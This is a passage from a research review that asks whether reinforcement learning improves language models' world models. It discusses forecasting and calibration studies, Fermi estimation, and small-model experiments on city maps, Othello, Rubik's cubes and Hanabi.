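These figures give a rough estimate of how much calibration contributed. Reliability can't exceed the calibration error multiplied by the largest gap in any group of forecasts. If the original model's largest gap was 20 percentage points, its reliability was at most 0.2 × 0.089, or 0.018. After RL without the division, reliability was at least 0.054², or 0.003. Better calibration would then explain at most 0.015 of the 0.023 improvement in the Brier score. The rest could come from better resolution, less random variation between answers, or fewer unusable replies, which were counted as 50% forecasts.

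Turtel and colleagues also simulated bets against the market. The ReMax model would have made a $52 profit on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1. Almost all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%, where the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. This suggests that the forecasts contained some information that the prices didn't. But the original model also made a profit, so RL didn't supply all of this information.

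### Separating bias, information and noise

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) later measured the sources of improvement directly. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B for 200 steps on questions about news events, using each of five proper scoring rules as the reward, and tested each resulting model on 965 other questions. In the test, 28.5% of the events happened, so always forecasting 28.5% would give a Brier score of 0.204.

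They fitted a statistical model that attributes the improvement to changes in bias, information and noise. Bias is a general tendency to forecast too high or too low. Information is the part of the forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is variation unrelated to the outcomes. The contributions below are the statistical model's estimates, given as percentages of the original model's Brier score.

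| Reward | Brier score | AUC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Logarithmic score | 0.165 | 0.741 | 6.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| Brier score | 0.165 | 0.751 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 3.7% |

Reduced bias was the largest source of improvement for all five rewards in the main analysis. The trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the original did, so part of what they learned was probably that most events in such questions don't happen. Platt scaling could have made the same correction. But with the Brier reward, more than a third of the improvement came from an estimated gain in information, which no monotone correction such as Platt scaling could have produced.

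The comparison between rewards is less certain. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both runs with three random seeds, both rewards gave an average AUC of 0.7395. The Brier-trained models still had more information by the statistical estimate, but they were also noisier, which may explain why they ranked events no better.

Sampling several answers from the original model is another strong control. The median of five forecasts scored 0.179, about a third of the way from the original model's usual score to that of the Brier-trained model. Its AUC rose to 0.742, matching that of a single forecast from the model trained on the logarithmic score. Sampling the original model five times therefore gives some of the improvement that RL achieves in a single answer.

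A model's forecasts could also become more informative because it got better at reading the summaries of recent news that came with each question. That would be a real improvement in forecasting, but it wouldn't show that the model represented politics or economics more accurately.

### Open-ended questions

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated about 52,000 training questions from news articles. Each question had many possible answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a given date. Training Qwen3-8B on these and 2,000 yes-or-no questions produced OpenForecaster-8B, which gives its best guess and the probability q that the guess is right. A correct guess scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one scores −q². Higher scores are better, and a guess with zero confidence always scores 0.

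When this score was the only reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions, because a correct guess made with low confidence earns very little (about 0.1 at 5% confidence). When the researchers added a full point for every correct answer, the share of these "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, q, so it doesn't encourage the model to exaggerate it.

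On 302 test questions from May to August 2025, OpenForecaster-8B had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and better accuracy than Qwen3-235B. An earlier run on 20,000 open-ended questions gives a clearer idea of where the improvement came from. On validation questions, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 22.4%, and the Brier score rose from −0.009 to 0.086. If the original model had given every answer a confidence of 19.3%, it would have scored 0.193², or 0.037. This would have produced almost half of the gain without improving any answers or distinguishing good guesses from bad ones. With the trained model's accuracy of 22.4%, the same calculation gives 0.050. The remaining 0.036 of the final score requires higher confidence in answers that are more likely to be correct, which the original model may already have managed to some extent.

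The same experiment found poor transfer between question formats. Training only on yes-or-no questions hardly improved the score on open-ended ones (from −0.009 to 0.004), and training only on open-ended questions didn't improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. The yes-or-no training questions came from a different source, so their subjects may also have differed. Still, a better understanding of world events should have helped with both formats, so the result looks more like the model learned how to answer each kind of question.

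Consistency between forecasts could be better evidence of a world model. If a model gives a 30% chance that a law will pass, it should give a 70% chance that it won't. Chandak and colleagues tested such relationships on questions about events up to 2028, but their paper reports two conflicting sets of results, which makes it hard to draw a conclusion. In the first set, violations fall by 44% on one measure and 19% on another. In the second, they fall by 15% and 4%, and consistency between an event and its negation gets worse.

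RL on unfiltered questions made the model worse at forecasting. Over 40% of the selected questions contained their own answer before filtering, so this run would have rewarded the model for spotting the answer in the question, which doesn't help it forecast. *Curating the Future*, the version of the work published in 2026, gives this finding more prominence.

### How much depends on the information supplied

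Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (March 2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" Mantic's software first researched each question and summarised the findings. The model then described several scenarios for when the event might happen, and a tool turned these into a probability. The reward was the Brier score, without division by the spread.

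On questions from a Metaculus tournament held in spring 2025, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. The score is logarithmic, with 0 for always answering 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. The rise means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual outcomes increased from about 65% to 69%.

Without the research and the tool, training added only 3 points instead of 7, and the trained model never scored as high as the untrained model did with them, so the research and the tool helped more than RL did. Mantic didn't report how much of the gain came from calibration. The training questions ran until December 2025, well after the tournament, so some of them may have revealed facts about the events in the test.

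The trained model made different errors from the other models, which made it useful in combination with them. The best mixture of five forecasts included two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This is some evidence that it contributed information the others lacked, but forecasts can also complement each other just because their random errors are unrelated.

Some enthusiasts claim that RL on forecasting gives a model a better long-term world model. In 2026, a developer working on this reported large improvements after letting a model search dated archives during training, so that it could find its own evidence without seeing the outcome. The same developer found that when the model was given a fixed news summary, performance levelled off at a point that depended on how much the summary contained. If training had greatly improved the model's own knowledge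 of the world, its forecasts would probably have depended less on the summary.

Training on the prices of heavily traded markets also transferred poorly to other questions. The suggested explanation was that people write a lot about popular questions, so the model learned to find other people's forecasts instead of reasoning independently. The larger gains with search tools could also come mostly from better searching. The reported tests didn't examine the model's internal representations.

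### AI forecasters in late 2026

The best AI forecasters now perform about as well as professional ones. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by Metaculus and others, placed them near the combined forecast of Metaculus users and behind the professionals. Newer results are stronger. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in October. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professionals and the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in spring 2025.

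This progress is weak evidence about the effects of RL on forecasting. According to Mantic, the most successful systems up to early 2026 combined a general-purpose model with software for gathering information, and to its knowledge nobody had trained those models specifically to forecast. Simple corrections also matter. The review describes a survey of bots from autumn 2025 in which the practice that best distinguished the more successful winners was setting a maximum and minimum for their probabilities. These limits protect a forecaster from the worst penalties without adding information.

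### Confidence in factual answers

Developers can also use RL to make a model's confidence better match its accuracy on questions with known answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that an ordinary right-or-wrong reward can make calibration worse even as accuracy improves, because it doesn't distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess. Chandak and colleagues saw this when they rewarded accuracy alone, and their model's Brier score became negative.

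Damani and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2025 called Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR). The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and earns 1 point for a correct answer minus the squared error of its confidence. This works out to exactly the score that Chandak and colleagues used. If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2pq − q²

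which is highest when q = p. The model therefore gains by stating its true chance of being right, and it gains more if it can also find better answers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* reports that adding a Brier score to a correctness reward has improved both accuracy and calibration. But the two parts of the reward may pull shared weights in different directions. A method called DCPO therefore applies separate training signals to the reasoning and to the stated confidence.

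Better calibration can carry over to subjects that never appeared in training. After RL on forecasting, OpenForecaster-8B was better calibrated on SimpleQA (difficult factual questions), MMLU-Pro (questions on many academic subjects) and GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), without access to news articles. Chandak and colleagues claim a general improvement in calibration but not in accuracy. One would expect accuracy to improve less, since practice at forecasting the news gives a model little opportunity to learn obscure facts.

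A model can become well calibrated on SimpleQA while getting almost every answer wrong. Suppose it is right 5% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer. The average squared error of its confidence is then 0.35. If it assigns 5% instead, the error falls to 0.048, although its answers are no more accurate. Calibration is useful because a developer can tell the model to reply "I don't know" when its confidence is low. But the improvement could come from learning one general fact, such as that it usually gets hard questions wrong.

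RL may teach a model to state higher confidence when its answers are more likely to be right. The test is whether its confidence is higher on questions it gets right than on those it gets wrong, and whether that difference grows after RL. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* includes an experiment on whether a probe of the model's internal activity can still predict which answers are right after strong calibration training. If the probe predicts this better than the model's stated confidence does, the internal activity contains information about the model's reliability that training hasn't taught it to express.

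### General estimation

A Fermi estimate is a rough answer to a question such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago, usually reached by multiplying several guesses. Errors can span orders of magnitude, so it makes sense to measure them in base-10 logarithms. An estimate ten times too high then has an error of 1, whatever the quantity.

If researchers ask each question several times, they can split the scatter from the distance example into two parts. The error of answer j to question i is

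error = b + u_i + e_ij

Here b is a bias common to all questions, u_i is the error specific to question i, and e_ij is random variation between answers. If u_i and e_ij average zero and are uncorrelated, the mean squared error is b² + var(u) + var(e).

If b is 0.3 and the standard deviations of u and e are 0.4 and 0.3, the typical error is √0.34, or 0.58, which is a factor of about 3.8. Halving every estimate would remove the bias, and averaging the logarithms of many answers would remove nearly all the random variation, reducing the typical error to a factor of 2.5. RL could make the same corrections without teaching the model anything about the quantities, as with the distance model's constant bias.

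Even part of the question-specific error may need no new knowledge to correct. Models may overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones, for example:

| True value | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 316,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 316,000,000 |

These estimates are wrong by a factor of about 4 on average, but they are in the right order. Increasing each one's distance from 10 million by a third on a logarithmic scale corrects all four. Real estimates are never this regular, but the example shows why removing the average bias is too weak a control. A better control is to fit a monotone curve to the original model's estimates on half of the questions and use that curve to correct its estimates on the other half.

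After a straight-line correction on the logarithmic scale, the remaining mean squared error is var(y)(1 − ρ²), where y is the base-10 logarithm of the true value and ρ is its correlation with the logarithm of the estimate. RL has to raise ρ to beat this control. If the true values have a standard deviation of 2 on this scale, raising ρ from 0.95 to 0.97 reduces the typical error after correction from a factor of 4.2 to 3.1. Random variation in the answers also lowers ρ, so researchers should average several answers from each model before comparing the models.

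Errors compound when a model's guesses are all wrong in the same direction. If a model multiplies five quantities and overestimates each by 30%, its answer is 3.7 times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel out. Asking the same model again doesn't help, because it will probably repeat the shared errors. RL could reduce them if the model can learn from the reward that a certain kind of guess is consistently too high. That would be knowledge about the world, though it might amount to one correction per kind of quantity.

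No published study appears to have trained a language model with RL on general estimation questions and then tested whether its knowledge of other subjects improved, or probed its representations before and after training. The forecasting experiments come closest, but most supplied information with each question and measured only the model's answers.

The missing experiment could use a few thousand countries, animals, companies and other things with many known properties. Researchers would train the model to estimate some of them, such as the populations of countries and the weights of animals, without giving it any articles. The reward would be minus the absolute error on a logarithmic scale, with no division by the group's spread. Researchers would leave some countries, animals and companies out of training entirely.

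The most informative test questions would ask about untrained properties of the trained items. If training on population questions corrected the model's representation of a country's size, the model should also estimate the country's number of schools better and compare the country more accurately with its neighbours. Improvement on countries absent from training would instead suggest better general habits or better recall. Questions about capitals or official languages would be a useful control, because a better sense of size wouldn't help to answer them.

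The researchers would give the original model the same tests, with a monotone correction and with several answers averaged. They would add the format-only run and the before-and-after probes described for the distance model. They would also change the model's encoding of a country's population to see whether its estimates of the country's schools changed. If the RL-trained model beat the controls on schools as well as population, and the probes became more accurate for the countries used in training, that would be good evidence of a better world model. If it only matched the corrected original model, RL would have taught the model how to state estimates it could already make.

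## Small models with a known world: when a task reshapes the internal map

Nobody knows exactly what a large language model's map of the world contained before a training task, so it is hard to tell whether the task changed it. Small models avoid this problem because researchers can specify a simple world completely, train a network on it from scratch, and check the network's internal activity against the truth. They can also add something new to the world and see whether the network puts it in the right place. Most of these experiments use next-token prediction or SFT, so they are only indirect evidence about RL. The main exception is a study of Rubik's cubes.

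### One world, seven tasks

Park built a world from 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants each, laid out on a flat map. Each city's name is a random number, unrelated to its location. A six-layer transformer learned to complete expressions such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, where the answer is a distance in tenths of a degree. The training data contained answers to seven kinds of question but no coordinates.

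| Task | Question |
|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? |
| Compass | Which of eight directions leads from one city to another? |
| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of a group of others? |
| Perimeter | How long is the boundary of a shape with cities at its corners? |
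| Crossing | Does the line between two cities cross the line between two others? |

Park first trained a separate model on each task. The crossing model did not learn its task, but the other six did, and a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates from each of them. Even a model trained only on distances had a readable map, although the probe had to supply the map's orientation because distances don't determine it. But the rest of the models' activity was quite different from task to task. Cities formed threads in the distance models, a sheet in the angle models and separate clusters in the compass models. CKA, which measures the similarity of whole layers of activity, fell as low as 0.48 between models trained on different tasks, and the distance models resembled the others least.

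Training on two tasks at once made the models' internal representations much more alike, with a CKA above 0.84 even between models that had no task in common. The crossing task also became learnable when paired with any other task, perhaps because the other task gave the network coordinates it could use. Varied training seems to lead networks towards a common map, which is a reason to expect less from training on a single narrow task.

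In plots of the single-task models' activity, the arrangement of the cities barely changed after the first 15% of training, while accuracy kept improving. A model can evidently get much better at a task after its map has stopped changing.

### A hundred new cities

Park then trained one model on all seven tasks and invented 100 more cities, called Atlantis, scattered around a point in the middle of the Atlantic. Park used SFT to teach the model about them with 100,000 examples of a single task, each involving at least one new city. To prevent forgetting, Park mixed in 20,000 of the original examples and a few examples of every task with only old cities. If the model had put Atlantis on its shared map, it should have been able to use the new cities in all seven tasks.

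For tasks with numerical answers, Park measured this with

improvement = log(E₀/E) / log(E₀/E₁)

where E₀ is the error on questions about Atlantis before fine-tuning, E is the error afterwards, and E₁ is the original model's error on ordinary cities. A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means that the model handles Atlantis as well as anywhere else. If the error falls from 1,000 to 100 and the error for ordinary cities is 10, the score is 0.5.

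Learning about Atlantis through angles considerably improved the model's answers about the new cities on every task, but learning through distances improved them only on the distance task.

Distance training also interfered with other tasks. Park fine-tuned the model on each of the 21 pairs of tasks, expecting a model trained on two tasks to do at least as well on any task as the better of the two models trained on only one of them. Models whose pair included distance generally fell short. Park also fitted a probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and used it to locate Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times larger when one of the two training tasks was distance.

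Missing information can't explain the failure. On a flat map, a new city's position can be worked out from its distances to three known cities that don't lie on one line, and the training set contained about a thousand examples for each new city. A model that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed it as accurately as any other region, so the location of Atlantis wasn't the problem either. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same trouble with distances.

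Park proposes that SFT on distances bypasses the shared map. The network may compute distances partly from the map and partly from features that only the distance task uses, which Park calls "hidden spaces". Gradient descent may store the new cities in those features if that reduces the training error more easily than changing the map. The model would then give good distances for Atlantis but answer compass questions from the shared map, where Atlantis is missing or in the wrong place. A network can therefore use one map for every task and still fail to update it when it learns something new.

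The evidence for this mechanism is correlational, as Park acknowledges. After fine-tuning, new cities tended to transfer better between tasks that had produced similar activity in the single-task models, but the relationship was noisy. Park did not alter the supposed hidden features to see whether the distance answers depended on them, or make the distance task's activity more like the others' to see whether transfer improved. Distance is also the only task that clearly behaves this way, so it is hard to tell which of its properties is responsible.

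RL updates weights with much the same gradient as SFT, so RL on distances could plausibly bypass the internal map too. But Park didn't test RL, and the model in that study had to learn about places that were new to it. A pretrained language model already represents roughly where Kampala is, so RL might correct that position instead of storing a new one elsewhere.

### Naming a city from its distances

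*Connecting the Dots* seems at first to contradict Park's result, because after SFT on distances and directions, its language models could say which city a code number stood for. The training set had about 25,000 examples for five hidden cities: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. The researchers added random errors of up to 200 km to the distances and rounded them to the nearest hundred, so that the model couldn't just match them to figures it had memorised. GPT-3.5's typical error on new distances over 2,000 km was 283 km.

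The models could also answer quite different questions about the hidden cities. When asked to choose a common food in a city from five options, with the four wrong ones taken from nearby countries, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer an average probability of 57%, against 20% for random guessing. The prompts contained no examples from which the models could have worked out the answers. Putting up to 200 of the training examples in an ordinary GPT-3.5 model's prompt didn't raise its scores above the baselines.

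The most important difference between the studies is probably that GPT-3.5 had already learned about the five cities in pretraining. It only had to connect a code number to Paris to use what it had learned about Paris, while Park's model had to create positions for new cities. A failed trial in *Connecting the Dots* supports this explanation. When the hidden city was Ankara, the fine-tuned models identified it as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They could distinguish Paris from London but had trouble distinguishing Paris from a small French city. The models seem to have chosen a famous place that roughly matched the data instead of computing a position.

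The training data also differed, because *Connecting the Dots* included compass directions as well as distances. This may have helped, although adding a second task did not cancel the harm from distance training in Park's experiments. GPT-3.5 was also much larger than Park's models, and its pretraining covered cities in far more contexts than their seven geometric tasks. Naming one of five famous cities on different continents is also a less demanding test than decoding coordinates.

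A later explanation requires even less change inside the network. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined several surprising results of this type. In many of them, fine-tuning with a small adapter had essentially added one constant vector to the model's activations, which pushed it towards a general concept. Training such a vector directly, with the rest of the model unchanged, produced the same kind of generalisation. A single constant vector couldn't distinguish five code numbers, so a model that learns five cities at once must change in some further way, though the extra change may be small.

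If RL improved the distance model's answers about a city's food or language, it might likewise have only strengthened the link between the city's name and a place the model already knew well.

### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

The idea that fine-tuning adds a small adjustment on top of existing abilities goes back at least to Jain, Kirk and colleagues' *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023). They pretrained small transformers on tasks such as counting how often a letter appears in a string, then used SFT to teach them to count the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a's, so a model that could already count a's could get the right answer by adding one.

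Models that had rarely counted b's in pretraining learned this shortcut, and they failed when the strings no longer followed the pattern. Jain and colleagues call such an adjustment a "wrapper". After fine-tuning with a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and made it worse at the new task. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the fine-tuned model. A distance model would be using a similar shortcut if it computed its old estimate and added 866 km.

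Jain and colleagues found something similar in models that write short stories. They pretrained a model on stories that included plot twists and then used SFT to stop it from writing them. In one version, 12% of its stories still had a twist, the same share as for a control model whose pretraining data contained none. After 30 steps of training to bring the twists back, the share was 56% for the first model and 31% for the control, which shows that fine-tuning had hidden the ability without removing it.

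When pretraining included plenty of b-counting, the model usually improved that ability instead of using the shortcut, unless every fine-tuning example fitted the pattern. Higher learning rates changed the underlying computation more. Jain and colleagues therefore found that wrappers are common under ordinary fine-tuning settings, but that fine-tuning does not always produce them.

Later results support this qualified version. In Park's experiments, SFT on angles added new cities to the shared map, so it did more than add a wrapper. The constant vectors that Wang and colleagues found are about as simple as a change can be, but they altered a model's answers on many related subjects. RL usually changes a model less than SFT does, so a wrapper is a reasonable first guess for short RL runs, but none of these experiments tested that guess directly.

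### Legal moves and good moves in Othello

Much of the research on world models in small networks started with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a grid of 64 squares, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a list of previous moves, without giving it the rules or showing it a board.

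They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games by expert players.

| Training games | Illegal predictions | Error of the best nonlinear probe for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Random legal moves | 0.01% | 1.7% |
| Expert play | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| None (random weights) | 93.29% | 25.4% |

When the researchers left out of training every game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the random-game model's error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%, so it hadn't just memorised its training games. They also altered the network's activity until the probe read a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same, so it evidently used its representation of the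 board.

The expert-game model looks like an example of a goal making a world model worse. It learned from people who were trying to win, and its activity gave a less accurate picture of the board. The researchers tested which squares each model relied on by changing the encoded contents of one square at a time and measuring the effect on the model's preferred move. The random-game model relied almost entirely on the squares that made the move legal, while the expert-game model was also sensitive to many others. This is expected of a model that predicts good moves, since strategy depends on the whole board.

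But the two models also had very different amounts of training data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports 132,588 expert games and about 23.8 million random ones, roughly 180 times as many. Random play also reaches many positions that experts avoid. A fair comparison would need equal numbers of games, but it still wouldn't test RL, because both models learned by predicting moves in existing games and received no reward for winning.

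Later work also revised the account of how the network stores the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had concluded that the representation was nonlinear because linear probes made errors on at least 20% of squares. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg showed that the network does represent the board linearly, and that a linear probe works well if it is trained to detect "my disc" and "my opponent's disc" instead of black and white.

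The choice of layer matters for interventions too. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on several versions of Othello's rules. An intervention in the last layer worked well early in a game but less well later in the game, when the layers before it had already done much of the computation.

### Keeping what the goal requires

Another objection is that probing an Othello network can't show whether it would have kept information that its task didn't require. *Do LLMs Build World Representations?* (Li, Cao and Cheung, 2024) points out that someone who knows every legal move can work out most of the board. A network that has learned to predict legal moves therefore needs nearly the whole board for its task.

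The study uses state abstraction, a theory from RL that describes how much detail about a situation an agent can discard. The most detailed abstraction it considers keeps everything needed to predict what happens next and which actions earn a reward. A coarser one keeps only the long-term value of each possible action, and the coarsest keeps only the best next action. For example, someone who only has to count the objects in each box can forget which objects they are, but then can't predict what will happen when somebody moves the key.

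To separate these levels, Li, Cao and Cheung gave language models a text-based task. The model reads which objects are in which containers, then chooses actions to reach a target arrangement. With only worked examples in its prompt, Llama2-13b succeeded 3% of the time, and SFT raised this to 88%. The researchers then trained probes on the activity at the point where the model chooses its next action. They adjusted each probe's score F for the score β that random guessing would get, using

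recovery rate = (F − β) / (1 − β)

so that 0% means no better than guessing and 100% means perfect.

SFT raised the recovery rate by about 40 to 70 points for several facts that the models needed to plan their actions, such as the direction of the next object to move. It raised the rate by less than 5 points for general facts about the world, such as the containers' names and the full list of what each contained. The models had become much better at the task without building a much more complete picture of the scene. When the researchers changed the task so that a previously irrelevant fact mattered, the fine-tuned models began to encode that fact.

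The information missing at the decision point was still present elsewhere in the network. Probes of the activity at the objects' own names in the prompt recovered the objects' containers about 96% of the time. The model kept the details there and passed on mainly what the next action required. A researcher who probed only the decision point could wrongly conclude that fine-tuning had destroyed the model's representation of the scene.

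These models learned through SFT, but RL could have a similar effect, since a reward also reinforces only the details that affect the answer. If a probe finds better distance information at the end of the question after RL training, researchers should also probe the activations at the city names, where a correction to the map is more likely to appear.

### Does a better world model help RL?

In *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance*, Gupta, Leslie and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better world model before RL leads to larger gains from RL. They trained transformers from scratch to solve 2×2×2 and 3×3×3 Rubik's cubes. The model is given the colours of a scrambled cube and must write a sequence of moves that solves it. It isn't shown the cube after each move, so it has to track the changes internally.

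Some models learned only to imitate shortest solutions to the cube. Others first learned to predict the colour of every square after a series of random moves, and a third group learned both tasks together. Learning to predict the colours, whether first or alongside the solutions, made the cube's current state easier to read with linear probes. It also made the models easier to steer: when the researchers replaced a model's internal encoding of the cube with that of a different cube, these models more often chose a good move for the new one. They therefore seem to have relied more on their representation of the cube.

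The researchers then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for solving the cube and 0 otherwise. As a control, they gave other copies more supervised training on the same additional cubes. The table shows the percentage of standard cubes solved within three moves of the shortest solution.

| Training before RL | Before extra training | After more supervised training | After GRPO | Gain from GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
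| Solutions only | 14.7 | 15.0 | 16.9 | 2.2 |
| Cube states, then solutions | 23.5 | 24.2 | 27.9 | 4.4 |
| Both together | 25.7 | 26.8 | 29.6 | 3.9 |

Models gained about twice as many points from GRPO after separate state training as they did without state training. Relative to their starting scores, the gains differed much less, at 15% without state training, 19% with separate state training and 15% with both objectives together. The models with separate state training had also seen more data. The jointly trained models are a closer comparison because they learned from the same solutions as the models without state training, though they were also given the colours of the squares.

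In a second experiment, Gupta and colleagues varied only the amount of state training, producing 41 models for each cube size. Across all 41, probe accuracy before GRPO correlated at 0.80 with the gain from GRPO on the small cube, but only at 0.35 on the standard one. Excluding the seven models with the lowest probe accuracy raised the correlations to 0.94 and 0.84. The table shows the average gain in six groups of models, ordered by probe accuracy. For the standard cube, this experiment tested only scrambles at most 11 moves from the solution.

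| Probe accuracy | Gain on small cube (points) | Gain on standard cube (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest (excluded) | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| Second | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Third | 17.5 | 4.9 |
| Fourth | 20.6 | 5.2 |
| Fifth | 22.3 | 5.7 |
| Highest | 23.9 | 6.0 |

The exclusion is easy to justify for the small cube because the weakest models solved at most 2% of cubes before GRPO, so they rarely produced a success for the reward to reinforce. A model with no state training stayed at 0.01% after GRPO, while the best model improved from 12.9% to 37.7%. But on the standard cube, the excluded models gained nearly as much as the best ones. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to their low starting point, which left them room to improve. Among the models that were not excluded, the average gain rose only from 4.7 to 6.0 points, so the high correlation reflects a consistent but small effect.

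Probe accuracy also correlated closely with how well the models solved cubes before GRPO (0.96 on the standard cube). State training may therefore have helped RL simply by producing more successes to learn from. If every cube were equally hard, a model that solved 14.7% of them would produce both successes and failures in 72% of groups of eight attempts, while one that solved 23.5% would do so in 88%. To separate this effect from that of a more accurate representation, researchers would need to compare models that solve equally many cubes but differ in probe accuracy.

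Other measures taken before RL can also predict its results. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu, 2026) found that, in language models trained on chess, test performance, reasoning quality and hallucination rate after SFT all predicted performance after RL. A probe score may predict RL results partly because it also reflects how well the earlier training went.

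When state training and solution training shared a fixed amount of data, using just an eighth of it for state training gave the best results in the longest runs. In that set-up, GRPO raised the share of small cubes solved from 61% to 77% when they were seven moves from the solution, and from 16% to 64% when they were nine moves away.

Better accuracy on each move could produce such a large jump on hard cubes without a new understanding of the cube. If a solution needs nine correct moves in a row and each is equally likely to be right, a success rate of 16% corresponds to about 81% accuracy per move, and 64% corresponds to about 95%. GRPO could have made the model track the cube more accurately, or choose better moves from the same internal picture. Probes before and after GRPO could help distinguish these explanations, but Gupta and colleagues report probe results only for models that had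 not yet undergone RL. Their experiments are good evidence that training a world model can make later RL more effective, but they don't test whether RL improves the world model.

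## Training in games and agent tasks: rules, tactics and dispositions

Games and agent tasks give RL more opportunity to improve a world model than single questions do. An agent acts, sees the result and acts again, so anticipating what each action will do helps it succeed. An agent that succeeds at enough multi-step goals must contain some model of its environment. But training can also change an agent's behaviour without teaching it more about how the environment works. The agent can learn a good tactic, such as trying another tool when the first one fails, or acquire a general disposition, such as putting its own payoff first.

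### A tactic that fits every obstacle

The puzzle games of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues show how a tactic can improve while beliefs get worse. In these games, a key normally opens a chest 80% of the time, but on some chests only a hammer works. If a share ν of chests have changed in this way, the probability that a chest has changed after the key fails k times is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

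With ν at 5%, the probability π after two failures is 57%. On the last attempt, the hammer succeeds with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π), so the hammer is better when π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. At 57%, a model that always chooses the hammer therefore gets more reward on average than one that chooses it 57% of the time. This is why RL moved the models' choices away from the true odds while closing 74% to 95% of the reward gap between the original models and the best possible player.

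When the pretraining games rarely showed a player switching tools in time, RL usually taught the model to switch on every tested obstacle or on none. In 138 of 210 runs, the model learned to switch on none of the nine obstacles. It learned to switch on all nine in 53 runs and on only some in 19. The successful models seem to have learned one general tactic of trying the other tool when the usual one fails. Each obstacle has only two candidate tools, so this tactic doesn't require knowing which tool suits which obstacle.

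Some runs failed because they had too little training. At one level of rarity, no run learned to switch with the standard number of attempts, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as many.

### Hanabi

Hanabi is a card game in which two to five players cooperate to play cards in order, from 1 to 5, in each of five colours. The maximum score is 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and have to use a limited number of hints to work out what they hold.

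*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) used RL to train Qwen3-4B to play the card game Hanabi through two scaffolds, the prompts and software that connect a model to the game. In the first scaffold, the game engine gives the model a list of what each hidden card could still be. In the second, which came later in training, the model has to keep track of this itself over more than 60 turns. RL improved the model's play by 156%, compared with 21% for SFT, and brought small gains on tasks other than Hanabi. The reward came from a stronger model, o3, which rated each move, so the ratings gave Qwen3-4B some of o3's knowledge of the game.

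*Playing with Fire*, a later study, tests whether such gains carry over to other scaffolds. A 4-billion-parameter model improved a lot on the scaffolds used in RL, which gave it plenty of information, but not on an unfamiliar scaffold that required basic knowledge of the game. Continuing RL on one scaffold could even make the model worse on another that it had already trained on. The model probably learned how to use the information that the training scaffolds supplied rather than how Hanabi works, because knowledge of the game should have helped with any scaffold.

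A 120-billion-parameter model, which played Hanabi better than the small model before RL, improved on all the unfamiliar scaffolds after similar training. The study concludes that transfer depends on how competent the model is at the task before RL. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and pretraining. Teaching the small model the basics of the game before repeating the RL would be a cleaner test.

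Liu and Sjoqvist describe a study by Xi and colleagues in which agents did worse in other environments after training in BabyAI, a simple simulated world. BabyAI listed the valid actions at every turn, and Xi and colleagues suspected that the agents had come to depend on this list.

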